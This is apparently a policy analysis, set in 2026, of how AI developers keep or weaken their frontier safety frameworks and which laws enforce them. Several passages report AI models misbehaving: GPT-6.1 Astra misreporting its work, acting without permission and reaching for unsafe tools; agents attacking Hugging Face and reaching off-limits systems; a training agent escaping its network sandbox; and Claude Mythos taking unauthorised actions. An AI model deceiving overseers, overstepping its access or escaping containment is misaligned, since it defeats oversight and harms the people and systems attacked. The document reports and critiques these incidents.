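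The evidence on Astra's behaviour was also mixed. In OpenAI's simulation of the test behind the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be correct because the tests differed, but OpenAI's announcement alone gave too favourable a picture.

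OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had just attacked another company, and both it and Anthropic were preparing to go public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted. Those pressures could explain the general pauses even without a framework. They explain the Critical designation less well, because it brought extra duties and no outsider could have imposed it. But announcing that a model can break into well-defended systems also advertises the model.

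It is also unclear how well OpenAI had staffed this work. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the attack. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had deceived users more often than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to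 CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

OpenAI made a real sacrifice when it gave up a planned launch the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. But GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, so the company lost an improvement rather than a whole product.

OpenAI's commitment is harder to identify. The thresholds in its 2025 framework concern what a model can do, whereas Jain was concerned about what GPT-6.1 Astra tended to do. The closest thing to a relevant commitment is a pair of statements from the preceding weeks. In August, OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and on 1 September it said that models as capable as Astra needed "a very high standard for alignment". Neither statement included a threshold for passing. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model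 it had held back to meet its safety standards, but outsiders still cannot tell which standard the model missed or by how much.

Commercial motives could have led to the same decision. Businesses do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work, and any software company might delay a product with that flaw. Jain said that the new model gave up less readily on difficult tasks, but that OpenAI had to stop this persistence from turning into unauthorised action.

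A shortage of computing power may have been another factor. Earlier that month, demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company already short of capacity loses less by postponing its next model, so OpenAI probably gave up less by waiting, though nothing published shows that the shortage influenced its decision.

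### A 30-minute rule and a second escape

OpenAI also paused work in September because of a separate incident with a different model. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access, by exploiting a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had added further precautions.

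The incident tested an unusually specific promise OpenAI had made in August. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the activity was a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff would then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they could not, the company expected them to pause the activity.

According to Mint, the monitoring system raised the alert after 15 minutes, well within the target, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. If the alert was in the top category, staff appear to have missed the deadline by about two hours. They may have had a good reason, or the alert may have had a lower priority. Because OpenAI had published a numerical target, outsiders can at least ask about the delay.

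As with the first pauses in July, the incident explains this stoppage better than the framework does. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that links the stoppage to a series of security incidents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), Sam Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position, and that the company had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. This is credible, but OpenAI has not published an estimate of the money or time it lost.

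### Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and later paused

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

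Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. It replaced the pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public safety goals and regular risk reports. Outsiders have more to read than under the earlier policy, but publishing a risk report is a much smaller sacrifice than halting a training run.

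The timing is a reason for suspicion. By February, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out some dangerous capabilities, so the old pledge was closer than ever to having consequences. The company may have changed its mind because experience had shown the rule to be unworkable, or because keeping it would soon require sacrifices. Both could be true, and the published reasons fit either explanation.

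The new condition may seldom apply. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If a few months is not a significant lead, Anthropic has promised to pause only in circumstances that Amodei considers rare.

Yet Anthropic slowed down twice in the following months. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned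 team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job. In mid-August, after the incidents but before the slowdowns were disclosed, Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. The incidents are therefore a more likely cause of the slowdowns than any standing rule.

In the second slowdown, Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said no incident had prompted it. The company wanted to improve the security of its model weights and its alignment work first, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI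 models to improve safety*.

By its own account, Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard than it met at the time, so it was not carrying out an old promise. The delay is therefore evidence that a company can restrain itself without a rule that compels it, but it is little evidence of whether the company's written framework constrains it.

#### What the delay cost

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from building models to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were about to follow. This may be a greater sacrifice than the six weeks, because the first group moved indefinitely.

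Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after its stock market debut, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a new share whose price had fallen sharply since its debut. But it suggests that a reputation for caution has commercial value, which can make up for the research time lost to a delay.

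Anthropic was also under pressure from critics. More than 100 people had protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of the debut, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan also reported unconfirmed rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption, which some experts dismissed as overblown.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even if all work stopped for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate. Anthropic delayed only one stage of the work, so the loss was probably smaller. The six-week delay still matters if rivals are only months behind.

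Amodei's proposals for legislation are stricter than what his company, Anthropic, is trying. He suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will test a 14-day wait.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz disputes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and is sometimes compelled by circumstances in ways outsiders cannot easily see. That fits the cases here better than a claim of consistent sacrifice or of pure public relations.

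EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by that date, which should soon provide a clearer test. If the company states which security and alignment results it needs before training starts, misses one and waits again, outsiders will be able to see it change its conduct to follow a written rule, to its own visible disadvantage. If it starts on schedule without publishing the criteria, they will have to take its word that the six weeks were enough.

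### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

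The company reasons that strict safeguards achieve less once the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. Publishing the exception in advance is better than inventing it later, and having to announce its use gives outsiders a chance to object. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September 2026 statements about Astra.

Still, the clause weakens OpenAI's commitment most when competition is strongest, which is when the commitment would be hardest to keep. To use the clause properly, OpenAI must also find out whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable to its own, and it may not have the information to do so. Altman and Brockman complained in late 2026 that they had made a costly safety decision without knowing what standards other developers applied. If OpenAI usually lacks this information, it will struggle to show that it has met the clause's conditions.

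They propose that developers share standards and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, so that careful companies do not fall behind. They suggest basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Shared standards would reduce the competitive disadvantage of restraint only if each company could trust the others' measurements.

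### Late documents at Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until mid-April. It had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, and at Seoul it had promised to be open about how it was carrying out its safety commitments. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model internally, and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. In August 2025 a group of British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

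People outside Google were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the label "experimental" did not change any risk to them or from them. Google can reasonably argue that it complied with the wording of the Seoul text, which sets no deadline for reporting on a model. But if a developer can postpone its report by calling a model experimental, it can decide when its promise takes effect.

In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework that applied only to future models, and said it would produce a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May and gave no public explanation. xAI launched Grok 4, then its most capable model, on 9 July, but did not publish the finished framework or a model card for Grok 4 until late August.

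Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, the lapse was in disclosure rather than in testing. Customers used the model for about six weeks before they could read the results, and they could not check it against the company's limits at launch because xAI had not yet finalised those limits.

Keeping these promises would have required little sacrifice. Google could have written its report earlier or launched three weeks later, and xAI could have finished a short document before a major release. When a company misses easy commitments, readers have less reason to trust it with harder ones. A company can be careless about paperwork and still take a dangerous test result seriously, but outsiders usually do not see the test results, so they have to judge it largely by the paperwork.

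### The White House commitments

Individual cases can mislead, because companies publicise their restraint and journalists look for broken promises. A systematic study avoids some of this selection bias. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the 16 companies that signed eight voluntary commitments between July 2023 and July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on what models can do.

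The researchers scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the required measures. The company may still have protected its weights, and companies have some reason to keep security details private. But they could have disclosed that an outside firm had tested their defences, or which recognised standard they met, without helping a thief. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose, in a form others can verify, how they are meeting their public commitments.

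The study measures whether companies appear to have done what they promised, not whether they did it because of the promise. OpenAI might have tested its models and published system cards without any agreement with the White House. To measure the promise's effect, researchers would need to compare each company's conduct before and after signing, or signatories with similar companies that did not sign. Even then, the companies that sign may already be inclined to comply.

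The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index uses more recent evidence on conduct, but it grades companies against reviewers' expectations rather than the text of one set of promises. A company can therefore score poorly without breaking a promise, or score well after removing a promise it would have broken.

### Is a commitment worth anything if the company can rewrite it?

Companies say they revise their frameworks because they have learned more, and some of the 2026 changes support that claim. In July, OpenAI found that its monitoring left out work that turned out to be dangerous, and it extended the monitoring. A framework should not prevent this kind of change. The first frameworks date from 2023, when developers had not yet seen hundreds of agents work together on an attack and could not have anticipated every safeguard that later models would need.

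Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording and target date of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed, so readers can compare results with the original promises. One completed goal was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and reported completing the goal on 6 October 2026, although it judged for itself whether it had succeeded.

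Critics reply that a promise is only useful if it holds when its maker would prefer to break it. If a company can remove a rule as soon as it becomes hard to follow, readers can only use the rule to predict what the company will do when following it is easy. In the meantime, an engineer might have joined Anthropic because of its pledge to pause, or a legislator might have relied on the pledge and decided that a law could wait. Publishing the reasons for a change does not restore what they gave up.

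Amodei accepts part of this argument. In his November essay he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Mowshowitz, who supports most of the essay's proposals, asks what would make them effective, since a developer that wants to evade the requirement to publish a risk report could write one that satisfies the wording and reveals little.

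The two sides are often discussing different changes. A company that tightens a rule, as OpenAI did with its monitoring, rarely breaks a promise. Loosening a rule is more suspect, and the timing is the best guide to the motive. A company has little to gain from relaxing a standard long before any of its models nears the point where it would apply. If it does so a week before a launch, as Anthropic did with insider threats in May 2025, it may have sound technical reasons, but the timing makes them hard to believe.

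Companies could reduce this problem by delaying when looser rules take effect. For example, a developer could apply a looser rule only to models whose training begins at least six months after the rule is published. Stricter rules would still take effect immediately. The developer would lose some flexibility and might occasionally have to follow a bad rule for half a year, but outsiders would know that it could not loosen the standard for its next model after that model failed to meet it.

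### Has anything tested G42's framework?

No publicly known event has tested whether G42 would keep its framework's commitments when doing so would hurt the company. G42 has not reported that a model reached a threshold, that it delayed a launch because its safeguards were inadequate, or that it paused development because its security was weak.

The closest thing to evidence is the missing result of the first annual external review, a commitment that was much easier to keep. The missing result is more like the lapses at Google and xAI than a decision to release a dangerous model.

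G42's commitment would be tested if Model B, already promised to a customer, reached the biological threshold a month before delivery. The company would have to restrict the sale until it achieved the required deployment mitigation level (DML), or persuade its Executive Leadership Committee to change the framework. A dated copy of the current text would help readers tell which it chose, because G42 does not promise to keep the old version online.

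## Laws and contracts that can enforce a framework

G42 wrote its framework voluntarily, so departing from it is not in itself illegal. A framework becomes enforceable if a statute requires a company to publish and follow one, if a regulator relies on it as evidence that the company is meeting a broader legal duty, or if a customer, investor or government makes it a condition of a contract or licence.

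California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes that require frameworks. The European Union imposes broader duties, and a company can show that it meets them by following a code of practice. The table shows the legal position as of early December 2026.

| Law | Companies covered | Outside checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The framework must describe the use of third parties | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
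| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | No compulsory audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same | Annual independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | External evaluators under the code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |

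### California's SB 53

SB 53 places its main duties on "large frontier developers". According to the National Law Review, a company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, reduces the risks it finds, governs itself and uses third parties to assess its work, but the company does not have to commission an audit.

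California law also requires developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore recover the redacted material.

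Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. An official finding that the company had broken its safety rules would probably harm it more than the fine.

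SB 53 also lets companies change their frameworks. They must publish any material change and their reasons for it within 30 days, but no official has to approve it. If the law covered G42, the company would break it by selling Model B without the filters its framework required, but might avoid a violation by first publishing a looser standard and then meeting it. The law makes it harder for a company to abandon a commitment secretly, but does little to stop it from weakening one openly.

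### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had launched it without safeguards its framework required at that level.

According to AllMind's news summary *OpenAI appears to have violated California’s AI safety law*, OpenAI contended that it did not need the disputed safeguards, which were meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI read its framework as requiring them only if a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It accepted that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should then have clarified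 the rule before the launch.

The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 sets a low floor: "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The Attorney General's office told the magazine it was committed to enforcing state law. There appears to have been no official finding on the release since.

The Midas Project has the better argument about timing, because a company can quickly fix an ambiguity it finds in its own rule. But a court may hesitate to punish a company for choosing one reasonable reading over another. This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, since a court could apply xAI's numerical limit more easily than G42's phrase "reliably elicit".

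### The lawsuits against OpenAI

California has since sued OpenAI, but press accounts of the complaint do not mention SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September, and filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November. The suit centres on the July attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

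California alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and gave the public a false picture of how it handled safety. The complaint cites more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI, by its own admission to the state, lost control of agents during tests. The company had disclosed only 27. A court has yet to rule on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

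The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. It would be far higher if the court counted a violation for every Californian reached by a misleading statement. The state is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for orders to stop the practices. Those orders could constrain OpenAI's research more than a fine would.

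The case also matters for companies that SB 53 does not cover, because the Unfair Competition Law has no computing threshold. That law can apply to a smaller developer that advertises safety measures it does not have.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing them of deceptive practices and of concealing ChatGPT's risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). It later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models without third-party oversight (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). If a court granted the injunction, OpenAI could continue that work only with outside oversight, which neither SB 53 nor its own framework requires.

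### New York, Illinois and the audit requirement

The California, New York and Illinois laws are very similar apart from the Illinois rules on audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a state office. A company that fails to file, or to correct false information, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). The office must also publish a list of the companies that have filed, so from 2027 it will be easy to see which developers accept that New York's law covers them.

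Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315*, also lists rules on the auditor's access, the audit report, how long companies keep records, and publication of the results. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

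An Illinois audit should count as a full third-party audit. Someone will examine the records before anything has gone wrong, which SB 53 does not provide for. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and the audit covers compliance, not the strength of the commitments.

Two Californian bills concern auditors. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow standards of conduct, and would have given the public a way to report misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had some protection in injury lawsuits. That protection would encourage companies to seek certification, but also to look for the least demanding certifier. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Governor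 Gavin Newsom had signed two bills on AI safeguards by early October 2026, but does not name them. AB 1405 and SB 813 may therefore not have become law, and their final text may differ from the versions described here.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure (DLA Piper, 2025). The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering.

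The safety and security chapter of the voluntary code of practice requires signatories to have a framework, which the Act does not require by name. A signatory can use its adherence to the code to show that it is meeting its duties under the Act. A company that does not sign has the same duties and must demonstrate compliance in another way.

Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also allocate the oversight and assurance roles that G42's original board combined. Independent outsiders must evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators after searching for them.

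The code's exception for similar models resembles G42's presumption that a model is safe if it scores below an outside reference model. But the code requires the developer to know a good deal about the reference model, including its design, capabilities and safeguards, while G42's rule requires only benchmark scores and someone's earlier verdict on that model.

Under the code, a company sends its full framework to the European Commission's AI Office and publishes a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European regulators may therefore see more than Californians do, while the European public sees less.

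Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. By early December the Commission had held these powers for four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them.

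### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal action has not displaced the state laws so far. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the main attempts, none of which is a statute:

- An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.
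- In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws.

Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law without Congress. He is broadly right about executive orders, which cannot repeal state statutes, but federal pressure can still lead states to change their laws. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department.

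Congress has the clearest power to change the legal position. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, covers developers training models above 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, outside audits and openness about risks. Illinois's audits would be an obvious candidate for a dispute over what counts as new.

On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed instead that state laws stricter than the federal one should survive. She had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author has not signed on to the changes. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which improves the prospects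 of her version.

Industry groups want one national standard because companies would otherwise have to follow 50 sets of rules. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that inconsistent requirements would burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This concern is fair for AI laws in general but much weaker for frontier frameworks, because the three state laws are nearly alike and reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. At the same event, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to block state rules for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI".

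### What the White House accord has produced

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, assessments by an independent "external auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

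This arrangement would address several criticisms of G42's governance, especially if the committee could order changes. But the accord does not create a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. A company could comply with the wording by hiring an evaluator to examine one narrow question.

On 3 December, officials and the six companies set a deadline of 31 December for each company to form its internal team and hire an external auditor, and a deadline of 31 January 2027 for each to have minimum standards for its internal controls. The companies "will aim" for their board committees to have met by the January deadline, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can use these deadlines to see which companies are late, but a late company would face no legal penalty.

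OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) earlier, on 16 November, and presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. A six-person Apollo team will work inside the company for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI are better than those METR had for its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. However, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

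In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's promise of evaluators with employee-level access. He is right that assessors given selected material have less access than an employee would. The assessments also focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so they will not show whether OpenAI has followed its whole framework.

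### Whether these laws reach G42

Computing power is the main test, and a rough calculation suggests that G42's best-known models, Jais and K2 Think, fall well short. Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a language model by multiplying together 6, the number of parameters (individual weights) and the number of training tokens. The estimates below include the training of the older models that developers built on, which were Meta's Llama 2 for Jais and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 for K2 Think.

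| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations | Share of California's threshold | Share of the EU's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 70B (2024) | 70 billion | About 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1% | 10% |
| K2 Think (2025) | 32 billion | About 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5% | 35% |

G42 could cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations if it chose to. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is plausible for that generation, together they would reach the threshold in about 33 days. G42 will probably use much of this capacity to serve customers, but its legal position could still change quickly.

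The thresholds could also change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and each year after, whether to update the definitions in SB 53, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Legislators would still have to make any changes.

G42 would find it harder to avoid the revenue test because SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue. Presight, a listed data-analytics company that G42 controls, reported 2024 revenue of about 2.2 billion dirhams (roughly $600 million), which alone exceeds the limit.

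Being based in Abu Dhabi would not necessarily exempt G42 from SB 53. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, expects California to apply the law to companies that sell AI products in the state, regardless of their origin. G42 has other links to California, including a supercomputer in Santa Clara set up with Cerebras. But these links do not make it a frontier developer without a model above the computing threshold. Hosting another company's large model does not either, because the definition covers whoever trained the model.

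If G42 placed Jais on the EU market, it would have the ordinary duties of a general-purpose model provider, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. The systemic-risk duties would apply only if a model passed 10²⁵ operations or the Commission designated it. When the Commission published its first list of signatories to the code in August 2025, G42 was not on it.

The United Arab Emirates' best-known AI policies, a national strategy and a 2024 charter of principles, do not require developers to follow a frontier safety framework.

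Based on these estimates, no frontier AI law currently compels G42 to keep the promises in its framework. General consumer law is a more likely means of enforcement. If G42 sold AI products in California while advertising annual external audits that had not taken place, the state could argue that it had misled customers. Prosecutors would still have to show that the statement was likely to deceive people, and a promise about the future is harder to challenge than a false claim about the past.

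### G42's agreement with Microsoft

Microsoft and G42 adopted an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, developed with the American and Emirati governments, when Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft described the agreement as binding and said that both companies would comply with American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. It also said that it could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London.

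This lets Microsoft penalize G42 from outside the company, which G42's governance board cannot do. It is less clear that Microsoft could use this power over Model B. The agreement predates G42's framework by ten months, so its original text could not have referred to the framework's thresholds and mitigation levels. A promise to obey rules on responsible AI also adds little if no such rule applies to the model.

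The companies did not publish the agreement when they announced it. Settling the question would require the clause on responsible AI and any later amendment that mentions the framework. It would also help to know whether either government can demand enforcement. Microsoft is G42's investor and business partner, so it might prefer to resolve a breach quietly.

### The conditions on American chips

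The Commerce Department made its 2025 authorisation conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not publish detailed terms with the announcement. Such conditions are mainly meant to stop chips, or the computing power they provide, from reaching China or other restricted users, so a company can meet them in full and still release a model that helps novices make a weapon.

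Recent American enforcement has had the same focus. On 16 November 2026, the department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, by adding it to the Entity List. Lau and colleagues also report that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

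Losing access to American chips would hurt G42 far more than a $1 million fine, so it has strong reasons to meet these conditions. Some of the work should also support its framework, because guards, access controls and logs that protect chips in a data centre can help protect model weights stored there, which would count towards a security mitigation level. These measures would do little to help a product reach a deployment mitigation level, because an approved customer in an approved country can still misuse the product.

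The US government could make chip licences depend on a current framework, a published external review and prompt notice of any breach. A customer could set similar conditions in a contract. For instance, a hospital group buying Model B could require G42 to state the model's threshold results and mitigation levels, give 60 days' notice before loosening either standard, and accept cancellation with a refund if an agreed auditor found a breach.
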